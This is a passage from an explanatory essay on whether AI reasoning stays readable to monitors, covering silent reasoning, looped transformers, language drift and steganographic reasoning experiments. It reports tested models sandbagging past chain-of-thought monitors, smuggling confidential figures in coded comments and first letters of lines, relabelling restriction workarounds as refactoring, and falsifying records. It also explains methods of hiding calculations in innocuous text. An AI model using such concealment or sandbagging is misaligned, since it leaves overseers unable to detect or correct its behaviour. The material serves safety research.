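Short, routine reasoning can disappear from the readable text before novel reasoning does, which is awkward for the familiarity argument because Premise 4 predicts that novel reasoning will disappear. Some familiar reasoning, such as multiplying two twenty-digit numbers, will stay visible because it is long. As models improve, however, the text will increasingly consist of long or unusual reasoning. Many kinds of misbehaviour, such as skipping a test or deliberately choosing a wrong answer, require reasoning that is neither long nor unusual.

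### Half an hour of mathematics in one pass

Researchers can measure silent ability directly by making a model answer without writing any reasoning. They often express the result as a time horizon, based on how long each problem takes people. A model with a no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) time horizon of ten minutes can solve about half of the problems that take people ten minutes.

The UK AI Security Institute used competition mathematics to measure how much reasoning models can do without a written chain of thought (CoT), and OpenAI published the results in Astra's system card. GPT-5.6 Sol had a no-CoT time horizon of 3.6 minutes, and Astra's was 30.9 minutes, 8.6 times as long. OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more kinds of task without written reasoning than earlier models could. Some of these tasks required an immediate numerical answer, so the model couldn't have moved its working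 into the answer or its tool use.

These minutes measure how difficult a problem is for people. Astra does not go through half an hour of human thought in one pass, and some problems that take a person half an hour may split into parts that a model can do in parallel. Competition mathematics may also be a poor guide to how much planning a model could do silently in a long software job.

The institute adds that the estimate may be too high because some of the problems, or close variants of them, may have been in Astra's training data (contamination). If so, Astra could have partly remembered its answers, which would make the test a flawed measure of silent reasoning. The result would still be an example of practice making a problem so familiar that the model no longer needs to write out the working.

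OpenAI does not plan to let users switch Astra's reasoning off, but the concern remains because Astra sometimes writes no reasoning even when it is allowed to reason at length.

### Better prediction, less need to write

In a November study of monitorability, OpenAI investigated what makes models able to reason without a chain of thought. It used this ability, along with how well a model can control its own reasoning text, as a proxy for monitorability. OpenAI found that base models with lower perplexity are better at reasoning without a chain of thought.

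Perplexity, the measure of surprise that Ivanova and colleagues used to look for missing steps, here measures how well a model predicts ordinary text it hasn't seen before. Researchers usually report its logarithm. If the probability a model gives to every correct token rises from ¼ to ½, its perplexity falls from 4 to 2 and the natural logarithm falls from about 1.39 to about 0.69. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who treats perplexity as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, the quantity that pretraining is designed to reduce.

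A likely reason for the link is that people leave out most of their working when they write. A textbook may give a problem and its answer with no steps between them, and a programmer may write the correct value in a line of code without explaining how to calculate it. During pretraining, the model can't write notes before it predicts the next token, so it has to do the working in its layers to predict these answers well. Pretraining therefore rewards silent reasoning directly, whereas outcome-based reinforcement learning lets the model write before it answers.

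If so, developers can't easily avoid the problem, because lowering perplexity is also a large part of making a model more capable. This helps explain why OpenAI's researchers expect monitoring to become harder as models scale, although they call both of their stand-ins imperfect. A model that can reason silently won't necessarily do so, and solving math problems without written reasoning doesn't show that it could hide a complicated plan.

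Perplexity has recently been falling much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity went from about 2% to about 14%. OpenAI measured perplexity on text from its own codebase, so the rate may be different for other kinds of text.

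*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 December, brings together evidence from several sources and reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and the no-CoT ability of the finished models built from them. In the post, draganover asks all the leading companies to publish this relationship, as OpenAI has done.

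Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a satirical summary written by an AI, reports some of the post's figures, so they are less dependable than those in the system card. According to this summary, an internal OpenAI model has an estimated no-CoT time horizon of 25 minutes (range 15 to 50), and the trend would reach an hour in 2027. The post also tested the relationship in 25 open-weight models. It excluded some Claude models because they kept writing out their reasoning when they were supposed to answer immediately.

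A correlation across models does not prove that better prediction causes better silent reasoning, because newer models also differ in size, data and design. Developers could get stronger evidence by testing one model at different points in its pretraining run, since its design stays the same while its perplexity falls.

### Running the same layers again

Developers can also increase silent reasoning by changing the network's design. In recurrent depth, the model uses some of its layers more than once before it writes a token. A network of this kind is called a looped transformer, and it works as follows:

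1. The first layers process the latest token, along with information from earlier ones.
2. A middle block of layers transforms the result.
3. The model feeds the block's output back into the start of the same block, and repeats this a number of times.
4. The last layers turn the final result into a token.

If there are a layers before the loop, b layers in it and c after it, and the model goes through the loop R times, then:

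depth per token = a + R × b + c

Suppose a network has 20 layers before the loop, 60 in it and 20 after it. One trip through the loop gives the usual depth of 100. Two trips give 160 and ten give 640, without adding any weights. Each extra trip takes more computing power, but the total may still fall if the model then needs fewer weights or writes fewer tokens. Fortune (2026) describes the method as a way to make models considerably more efficient.

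A looped transformer still turns its result into a token at the end of each pass. If it loops only a few times, the effect is similar to adding a few more layers, and any long chain of steps still has to pass through the text. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) treats it as an open question whether looping has anything to do with hiding chains of thought.

Latent reasoning, meaning reasoning that never appears as text, can allow much longer chains of computation. A model could pass its top-layer activations straight back to the bottom layer as the input for the next step, without choosing a token. Critics call the result "neuralese". After S such steps, the model could have completed a chain of L × (S + 1) layers. The formula is the same for written reasoning, but here a monitor would have no text to read. The necessity argument would then fail completely,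 however difficult the task.

A looped transformer with enough loops would have much the same effect. Some researchers therefore worry about even a few loops, because a developer that has made looping work can easily try more.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

To see how Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used an expanded version of the evaluations that Guan and colleagues had published. It gave monitors three different views of each model's work:

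| What the monitor could see | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for longer chains |
| Actions and outputs | Higher |
| All of these | Lower at most lengths |

Astra scored lower mainly because it wrote less. At the same reasoning effort setting, its chains of thought were substantially shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. In three of the evaluations, the gap in scores largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of the same length.

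In two others it didn't. One of these gave Astra a health question along with a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought appeared independent of the opinion. The same failure occurred in the hint experiments, and longer reasoning does not fix it.

In one set of coding tasks, Astra also tended to describe its workarounds for restrictions as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol described its own more openly as bypassing the restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard Astra's wording as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

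Astra's better score for actions is less reassuring than it looks, because in one test it scored better by hiding information less well. Both models smuggled confidential figures out in a conference report. Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol used subtler places such as image captions and the first letters of lines. In two other evaluations, however, Astra acknowledged outside influences more often in its final answers.

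In a further experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy storage system and tested whether a monitor that read only the chain of thought could detect the successful attacks. At first it detected all of them. When OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was reading its reasoning, without asking it to evade the monitor, the detection rate fell substantially. Astra wrote much less, and some successful attacks at the highest reasoning efforts contained no written reasoning. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every attack.

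Seeing a model's actions helps less with sandbagging, because a deliberate wrong answer can look just like a mistake. OpenAI asked Sol and Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read their chains of thought caught nearly 100% of the questions Sol sandbagged, but fewer than 11% of those Astra sandbagged. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring was given everything except the instruction to sandbag, and it caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

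In most of these tests, researchers told the model to misbehave. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that doesn't require a chain of thought. But the more a model can do without a chain of thought, the more kinds of misbehaviour that includes, and the mathematics results suggest that this ability has grown a lot in one generation.

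### Looping, or a more capable model?

In the week of Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in an early reaction, said this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. Greenblatt mainly worried that developers would scale up the method until models did nearly all their reasoning in activations. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides of the argument had co-written the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability.

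Pachocki, another of that paper's authors, replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In the earlier example, that would allow two trips through the loop but not ten. This answered the fear that Astra already did most of its reasoning in activations, and at least one early critic, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, said the design was less bad than he had assumed.

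It did not settle why monitorability had fallen. Korbak, then working at OpenAI, attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or to direct pressure on the chain of thought. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gave a fuller explanation a few days after the release. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, which makes it less clear which reasoning is left unsupervised. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them smarter even when they write no reasoning.

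In the system card, OpenAI makes a narrower claim about architecture than Korbak did. It is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning text, but it does not rule them out as a cause of Astra's increased ability to reason without a chain of thought. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes do improve this ability.

Critics think the drop is too large for general progress alone to explain. One critic roughly extrapolated from Astra's overall ability and estimated that its no-CoT time horizon should be five to nine minutes, far below the 30.9 minutes that the UK AI Security Institute measured. The critics also point out that OpenAI reported in March that models became less able to control their reasoning text with further post-training (training after pretraining), but Astra became more able to do so during reinforcement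 learning. Something besides general progress seems to have changed, though not necessarily the looping.

The December analysis offers some support for the critics. OpenAI included Astra when fitting its trend line for perplexity and silent ability, which pulls the line towards Astra and makes the model look more typical. According to Barlark, when draganover fitted the line to earlier models only, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was about 8 standard deviations above the line on another. Gaps that large are very unlikely to be random scatter if the line is right. But a line fitted to older models may not hold for newer ones, and test problems in the training data could also lift a model above it.

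Pachocki's figure for depth does not rule out a substantial effect from looping. Depth limits the longest chain of steps, but the number of problems a model can solve need not rise in proportion to depth. A modest increase might let the model finish many calculations that were previously slightly too long. A model can also improve a great deal at the same depth by learning shorter methods. The most plausible reading of the public evidence is that better pretraining and the change in architecture both contributed, in unknown proportions. OpenAI could measure these contributions by training two models to the same perplexity on the same data, one with loops and one without, and comparing what each can do silently.

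If the critics are right to blame the architecture, a developer could address the loss of monitorability by removing loops. If OpenAI is right, the loss comes from the same improvement in prediction that makes each new model more useful, and stopping it would mean giving up much of that progress. Even that might not be enough, because a change in design could increase what a model can do silently while its perplexity stays the same. OpenAI is looking into monitors that read activations directly. It has also promised not to let monitoring degrade "beyond a limit", which the system card does not specify, without new ways to demonstrate alignment.

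## Drift: how reinforcement learning changes the wording of reasoning

A model may write out its reasoning but use words in a way that nobody else can follow. According to Premise 4 of the familiarity argument, novel reasoning will depart from ordinary language, so models that learn new methods through reinforcement learning should also write more strangely. Researchers call this kind of gradual change drift. Some models have clearly drifted, but it is much less clear why, or whether novelty contributed.

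### Why the wording is free to move

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict every token of its training examples, including the reasoning, so training penalizes wording that differs from the examples. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards the final answer, so a model that multiplies 47 by 36 in private shorthand gets the same reward for the right answer as one that writes plain English.

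Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, turned this observation into a proof. They define drift as a model's average distance from human writing:

drift = average over prompts of Σ P(text) × ln(P(text) ÷ M(text))

P(text) is the probability that a person would respond to the prompt with a given text, which includes both the reasoning and the answer. M(text) is the probability that the model would, and the sum covers every possible text. If there are only two ways to write a step, and people use plain words 90% of the time and shorthand 10%, a model that does the same has a drift of 0. A model that uses plain words only 9% of the time has a drift of 1.85, and each further tenfold drop in its use of plain words adds about 2.

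Outcome-based reinforcement learning sets no limit on drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning keeps it below a fixed limit. Sullivan and Koller prove that reinforcement learning sets no limit by imagining a series of models that are increasingly likely to write the reasoning a person would be least likely to write, and then give the right answer. The reward never falls, but the drift grows without limit. This shows only that such drift is possible, though, and they cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

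In a further theorem, they prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn, and they conclude that developers will have to accept more drift to keep improving their models. But their definition of drift counts answers as well as reasoning. A model that is always right never gives the wrong answers that people sometimes give, and that alone makes its drift infinite, even if it explains every step in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller argue that, on problems people can't solve, a model with human-like reasoning would have to follow wrong reasoning with right answers, so its words must have changed meaning. But the model could write new, correct reasoning in familiar words. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect strange wording on hard problems.

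### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example | Effect on a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Shortening | An OpenAI coding model writes "Many details. Hard." | Small, as long as the missing words are easy to restore |
| Mixing languages | DeepSeek-R1-Zero switches between English and Chinese | Small, if the monitor knows both |
| New uses for words | OpenAI's o3 calls whoever may be checking its work "watchers" | The text looks ordinary, so the monitor may misread it |
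| Repetition that does no work | o3 strings together words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" | The monitor can't easily tell whether the passage is empty |

Only the new uses necessarily involve a change of meaning. R1-Zero mixed languages often enough that DeepSeek introduced a reward for keeping to one language, but Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people mix languages too, so this mixing may not be drift in their sense. The Chinese words in the reasoning of a later model, DeepSeek V3.2, usually fit the English around them, as when it wrote the Chinese for "at least".

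### How o3's vocabulary changed

The best-documented case is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Its chains of thought used "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" far more often than ordinary web text does. According to The Decoder, some of its odd terms had fairly stable meanings. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, and "fudge" and "cunning" seemed to go with rule-breaking. But the meanings of "illusions" and "overshadow" shifted between passages.

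In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of versions of o3 saved during capability training, before any safety training. The researchers examined what they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the work. As training went on, o3 used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly used them for overseers or scoring systems that were not part of its task. It also came to use "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for almost anything to do with safety or testing.

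Terms such as "scoreboard" look so ordinary that the researchers needed extensive manual reading to spot them. They are more troublesome for a monitor than "marinade", which is obviously odd. Many passages were still easy enough to follow. In one test, o3 had been told not to use code. While considering whether anyone would notice if it did, it wrote, "They can inspect vantage of conversation".

This is good evidence that the meanings of words can drift in a leading model during capability training. But it is weak evidence for premise 4, because the model had given new names to familiar ideas, such as wondering who is checking your work.

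### Does a new task bring new wording?

Sullivan and Koller tested the link with novelty more directly. They trained copies of three base models, each with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, on school word problems. Some copies were trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and others by outcome-based reinforcement learning. The Qwen model could already solve about 61% of the problems but often carried on and invented another question, so most of its improvement came from learning to stop. The Llama and Gemma models could solve only about 8% and 3%, so they had much more to learn.

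To measure legibility, the researchers showed other models the beginning of each chain of thought, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer it would reach. For Llama and Gemma, the other models did worse on reasoning from reinforcement learning than on reasoning from fine-tuning, by 0.24 and 0.17 on a summary score. For Qwen, the difference was almost zero (0.02 in the other direction). The pattern held when the researchers compared copies with similar accuracy.

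So the wording suffered where the task was new to the model, as premise 4 predicts. But a task that is new to a model is also hard for it, and a muddled solution is hard to follow whatever its wording. Even after reinforcement learning, Llama solved only 23% of the problems and Gemma 12%. In one example, Llama confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it, which may be an ordinary mistake. The fine-tuned copies had also learned from human solutions, so they set a high standard of readability. And because these were school problems, with methods that every monitor knows, the experiment does not show what happens to the wording when a method is new to everybody.

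### Shorthand, accident or aimless change

One possible reason for drift is efficiency. Tokens cost money, so developers often give long reasoning slightly less reward, and a shorthand known only to the model could pack more into each token. The best argument for this explanation is that unreadable passages seem to be useful. Sullivan and Koller report that Jose (2025) removed the illegible parts of several models' reasoning and found that the models then did considerably worse. They also cite Zhu and colleagues (2026), who prompted models to compress text until people couldn't read it, but found that little was lost when a model read it afterwards.

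Yet the shorthand that outsiders can inspect does not always save tokens. In puzzles about animals, DeepSeek V3.2 shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", but each abbreviation takes two tokens and each full word takes one. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written in full. Repeating "disclaim" does not obviously save o3 any tokens either.

Training may reward some habits by accident. GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, gives the same credit to every token in an attempt. If two attempts out of four succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1, and a stray word that appears in both gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. This accidental credit should average out over many attempts, but a useless word can also persist because it tends to occur next to a useful step. When a user scattered words that o3 often uses in its reasoning through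 a prompt, o3 ignored them and did the task, whereas other random words distracted it. This suggests that the words carried little meaning for o3, although a word may function differently in a prompt than in the model's own reasoning. Jose's result suggests the opposite, but removing text can disrupt a model even if the text didn't contribute to its reasoning.

A change can also spread without any reward, as long as nothing opposes it, much as isolated human communities develop dialects that nobody planned. Sullivan and Koller found something similar when they trained copies of the same model on the same problems with different random seeds. For Llama and Gemma, copies trained by reinforcement learning were worse at understanding one another's reasoning than fine-tuned copies were. This suggests that the copies were not all moving towards a single most efficient shorthand. It also makes monitoring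 harder, because a developer could not rely on another copy of a model to understand one that had drifted.

*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* speculates that o3's wording formed under adversarial pressure and helped it evade monitoring. This fits poorly with OpenAI's finding that the new uses of words spread before any safety training.

More than one explanation may be right. A researcher who worked on the OpenAI study has said that the extreme repetition came almost entirely from o3's later safety training, in which the model imitated examples of reasoning. The researcher attributed the changes in meaning to its training for capability. If so, the repetition is poor evidence about what outcome-based reinforcement learning does.

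### Notes to oneself

Some people who have read o3's reasoning from before its safety training compare it to hurried phone notes that only the writer can understand. Others argue that much apparent drift is human shorthand that models learned in pretraining. In one chain of thought, a model wrote a Chinese character that sounds the same as the correct one, which is an easy mistake to make on a phonetic keyboard. Models do not type, so it had probably learned the mistake from people's rough work. On this view, the shorthand is a familiar way of writing, and a monitor trained on the same text should be able to read it.

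The usual reply is that this is not very reassuring, because people write private notes for a reader who already knows what they mean. A monitor could therefore miss a plan in a model's notes even if the model didn't intend to deceive. Imitation also doesn't explain why o3 uses "Redwood" for safety testing in general, since nobody uses the word that way in their notes.

Sceptics answer that a little new jargon does not amount to a new language. They also argue that the strangest examples all come from o3 and its close relatives, and that these examples should count as one piece of evidence because later models may have learned from o3's text. Other companies' models, including some that are more capable than o3, write much more readable reasoning. People who expect drift by default reply that those companies may have trained the reasoning to be readable. The sceptics object that this reply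 could explain away any readable model. Their objection is reasonable, but outsiders can't settle the question while most developers don't disclose what pressure they have put on the chain of thought.

The evidence on later OpenAI models is mixed. *OpenAI's myopia* describes their reasoning as much less obscure than o3's. But METR found similar fragments in GPT-5, such as "Ear illusions", and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% in GPT-5. The larger problem with GPT-6 Astra was that it wrote less reasoning. Drift also affects the text users see. Sullivan and Koller mention online translators for "Claudish", the idiom of Anthropic's Claude models. These translators turn "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge".

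### Where a word comes from

A word such as "marinade" is hard to trace in a company's private training runs. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced a much more common word, the "wait" that reasoning models write before they reconsider a step. They measured how often 120 models and intermediate versions wrote it.

Reinforcement learning almost never introduced the word "wait". In 18 runs that started from base models without it, accuracy on mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but only one trained model used the word more than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models began using it after fine-tuning on other models' reasoning. In OLMo-3, whose developers released every stage of training, the word became common when they added reasoning examples late in pretraining.

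Once a model used the word "wait", the effect of reinforcement learning on it depended on the training recipe. OLMo-3's developers used a recipe that raised its frequency from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens. The word also lost some of its form, much as common words do in human languages. The share of uses followed by a comma fell from 89% to 38%, and sentences that began with "wait" shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1. Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write "wait" and then applied their own recipe. The model stopped using the word entirely, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

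They also tested what the word indicates. They gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error, and checked whether it soon wrote "wait":

| | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The word "wait" had become a slightly better sign of an error, but it also gave more false alarms. A monitor trained to give "wait" a certain weight in one version of the model would therefore misjudge the next version. AI judges can also get the direction of such changes wrong. In a sample of 60 sentences, one of two AI judges found that the model revised its work less often after training, while human experts found that it did so more often.

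All this supports premise 1, because the models mostly learned the word "wait" from text, and reinforcement learning then changed how they used it. The same may not be true of o3's stranger terms, since "wait" is an ordinary English word used in its ordinary sense.

### Monitoring does not simply decline

Reinforcement learning can make models easier to monitor at first, even if it changes the wording of their reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) followed two small models through 800 steps of reinforcement learning, using g-mean² and tests that mostly involved planted hints. Monitorability usually rose quickly, then levelled off or slipped. By its peak in the first 300 steps, the average score had risen by 0.17 with instruction-following data, 0.15 with a mixture of all the data and 0.06 with science questions, though choosing the peak will have inflated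 these figures a little. Later gains were smaller, and training on mathematics alone lowered the score by 0.04.

These gains in monitorability did not track gains in capability. The smaller model became highly monitorable when trained only to follow instructions, but its performance fell substantially. Xiong and colleagues think monitorability rose mainly because training narrowed the range of what the models wrote. On medical questions, for example, versions of the smaller model with less varied responses tended to be easier to monitor (the correlation between variety and monitorability was −0.82). That fits the familiarity argument, since a monitor should do better when a model keeps to a few established patterns.

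The attention analysis suggests a less reassuring explanation for the rise in monitorability. As monitorability rose, the models attended more to the prompt, while attention from their answers to the reasoning tended to fall. The hints were in the prompt, so a model could score better by reading it closely and mentioning the hint, even if its written reasoning had no more influence on its answer than before.

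The difficulty of the training problems also affected the smaller model's average score, which was 0.21 after training on problems it usually failed and 0.39 after training on easy ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model succeeded too rarely on the hard problems for training to establish consistent patterns. Sullivan and Koller found something similar with tasks that were new to their models, but the result here can be explained without new language.

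At a much larger scale, OpenAI's December 2025 study found no material loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues say the same study showed early gains that often levelled off or reversed. Both descriptions can be right, because a score can fall from its peak and still end near where it began.

A model's monitorability score can also stay steady while its reasoning changes in ways that matter. OpenAI discovered that AI graders had accidentally seen several models' chains of thought while scoring the models during training. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear reduction in monitorability but does not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes one such effect. Suppose a model mentioned power-seeking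 goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those attempts. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goals, and its monitorability score would stay the same because the rest of its reasoning had not changed. Redwood Research considers this unlikely and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

### When training on answers changes the reasoning

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model can learn to produce reasoning that hides bad behaviour even when training scores only its output. This effect, known as spillover, has two mechanisms.

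The first is generalisation. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to make its answers look safe may start to make its reasoning look safe too.

The second arises because the answer depends on the text before it. Suppose half of a model's chains of thought look safe, and the model gives a safe-looking answer after 90% of these and 50% of the others. If only safe-looking answers are rewarded, 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.25), or 64%, of the rewarded answers follow safe-looking reasoning. Training reinforces the whole attempt, including the reasoning, so safe-looking reasoning becomes more common even though no grader has read it.

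That would be welcome if the model's behaviour also improved, but the model may keep misbehaving in ways the grader misses while its reasoning no longer reveals the misbehaviour. The paper proposes two countermeasures, which together gave better monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 had a strong incentive to falsify records. Between the end of its capability training and its release, its rate of misaligned actions in this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and its rate of metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI did not know whether o3 had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing such thoughts down. Spillover may not be the cause, because the safety training also included examples of reasoning.

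Preventing drift can cause a similar problem. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat at coding tasks despite instructions not to. One run used a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. The model trained with the penalty cheated with unfaithful reasoning, while the other reasoned faithfully. One possible reason is that the original model would rarely have said it was about to disobey, so the penalty discouraged saying so. Two runs can't establish this, but they suggest that a model can keep its original wording and still become harder to monitor.

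### Why Claude's reasoning reads so well

The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models looks much more like ordinary prose than o3's. *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* suggests two reasons. Claude's chains of thought are usually much shorter, and Anthropic put some training pressure on the reasoning of models before the Claude 4.5 series, then used text from those models to fine-tune later ones. Kou and colleagues' results make this kind of inheritance plausible, since most of their models acquired "wait" through fine-tuning on reasoning.

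Some of the pressure was accidental. Redwood Research reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that the training process exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident at Anthropic.

None of this proves that the pressure made Claude's reasoning readable. Reasoning shown to a grader may not affect its scores, and o3's safety training seems to have made its reasoning more repetitive, even though the training included examples for o3 to imitate. Anthropic could test the suggestion by fine-tuning one of two copies of a base model on earlier Claude reasoning, then giving both copies the same reinforcement learning. If the copy without the fine-tuning drifted much further, Claude's clear prose would be poor evidence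 that reinforcement learning alone leaves reasoning readable.

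## Hidden codes: whether a model can reason in a form readers do not recognise

A hidden code is harder to notice than strange wording, because the text reads like ordinary reasoning about some other subject. Premise 4 names hidden codes as one form that novel reasoning might take. Developers rely on the argument that if a model can't carry out a plan without writing out its reasoning, and its chain of thought contains no such plan, then it presumably isn't carrying one out. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) points out that this argument fails if the model can disguise its reasoning about the plan.

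### A message, a code and a disguise

Steganography means hiding a message so that nobody notices there is one. Suppose a model has to multiply 47 by 36 and hide this from its monitor. If it already knows the answer, it can hide 1692 in a letter about gardening. This is steganographic messaging, and it involves no calculation. If the model instead works through the multiplication in a private shorthand, such as "vb 1410 kel 282 oss 1692", it is using encoded reasoning. The monitor can't follow the shorthand but can see that it is there. In steganographic reasoning, the model does the multiplication inside the gardening letter, storing 1410 and 282 in the text so that it can read them back and add them.

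Hidden messages could let one copy of a model pass information to another, but they don't help a model work anything out. A developer can treat encoded reasoning as suspicious without being able to translate it. Only steganographic reasoning would let a model do long calculations in monitored text without being detected. It also differs from the false justifications models wrote in Anthropic's hint experiments, because those models did not need the text to reach their answers.

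Earlier experiments had produced hidden messages and encoded reasoning by training models against monitors, but Schulz and colleagues know of no earlier demonstration of steganographic reasoning, and no one has observed it in a released model. They give three possible explanations for its absence: training puts little direct pressure on the chain of thought, models have too little control over what they write there, or the ability is hard to learn. To test the third, they turned the chain of thought off and had models hide the calculation in an ordinary answer, where control is much less of a problem.

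### Four jobs at once

In each test, the model answered an everyday request while doing an unrelated calculation and writing every step of it into the answer in disguised form. Another model, acting as the monitor, rated how suspicious the answer looked.

One task was to track whether a running total was odd or even, which takes one bit per step. A Transformer can do this in parallel without writing anything, so a right answer doesn't prove that it used the text. The researchers therefore added a shell game, in which a ball starts under one of five cups and a series of moves rearranges the cups. Recording the ball's position takes log₂(5), or about 2.3, bits. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no Transformer of fixed depth can follow the ball through an arbitrarily long game unless it writes the position down.

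The researchers first gave eight models, most of them among the best available, a code and some worked examples. Several models could accurately hide values they had been given without arousing suspicion. When they also had to calculate the values, essentially none managed to be both accurate and inconspicuous. They typically recorded the first few values correctly and the rest no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues infer that the models worked out those first values in their activations and used the code only to record them. In the shell game, no model did better with hidden reasoning than when it answered immediately, but GPT-5.5 did do better when it encoded its reasoning without trying to disguise it.

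Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. A model with 35 billion parameters learned encoded reasoning almost at once and messaging within about a hundred training steps. After 760 steps of training in steganographic reasoning, it recorded 69% of the odd-or-even values correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that got the first two of the five values in each test right and guessed the other three would average about the same, (2 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 5, or 70%.

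A model might fail under reinforcement learning only because it never happens to try the right behaviour, so Schulz and colleagues also trained six models on finished examples. Some learned steganographic reasoning, but they needed 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as they did for messaging. Others had not learned it when training stopped, in several cases after about ten times as many steps as messaging had needed.

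Their explanation is that the model has too much to do in each pass through its layers:

| | Read back the last value | Work out the next | Put it into code | Continue an unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Encoded reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steganographic reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The experiments were not designed to test this explanation. If the explanation is right, an unfamiliar code is a smaller obstacle than the familiarity argument suggests. The models very quickly learned to calculate in a code that looked meaningless, as long as they had nothing else to write.

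### Where hiding is easy

The exception was a packing puzzle, in which the model tries several combinations of items and chooses the best. It doesn't much matter which combinations the model tries, so it can use those choices to record hidden values without making the visible answer harder to write. Schulz and colleagues think this reduces the task to something like encoded reasoning.

Of nine models, only GPT-5.5 could do this from instructions and examples. It recorded all 24 hidden values correctly and gave the right final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. With reinforcement learning, the 35-billion-weight model learned to do it in about twenty training steps when every correct hidden value earned a reward. When only the final answer earned a reward, that model learned nothing, but a 397-billion-weight model began using the code for its working,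 without being rewarded for doing so, and was always right by step 30.

The last finding is the most worrying, because outcome-based reinforcement learning also rewards only the outcome. However, the researchers had supplied the code, whereas a model in ordinary training would have to invent one and discover that using it helped.

The researchers also corrupted one hidden value, much as Jia and Mu had done with visible steps. Beyond the first three or four values, none of the successful models returned to the correct sequence. Most carried the error forward, which is good evidence that they relied on the hidden text to reach their answers.

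These results don't show how likely a model is to reason this way in normal use. The hidden calculations were trivial compared with planning an escape from a developer's computers, and the models had much more help than ordinary training would give them. But the researchers could afford intensive training only for models well below the frontier, and within each kind of test the more capable models were the ones that succeeded. The records of AI agents at work are also full of arbitrary choices, so the packing puzzle may be less unusual than it looks.

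### Reasoning under restrictions

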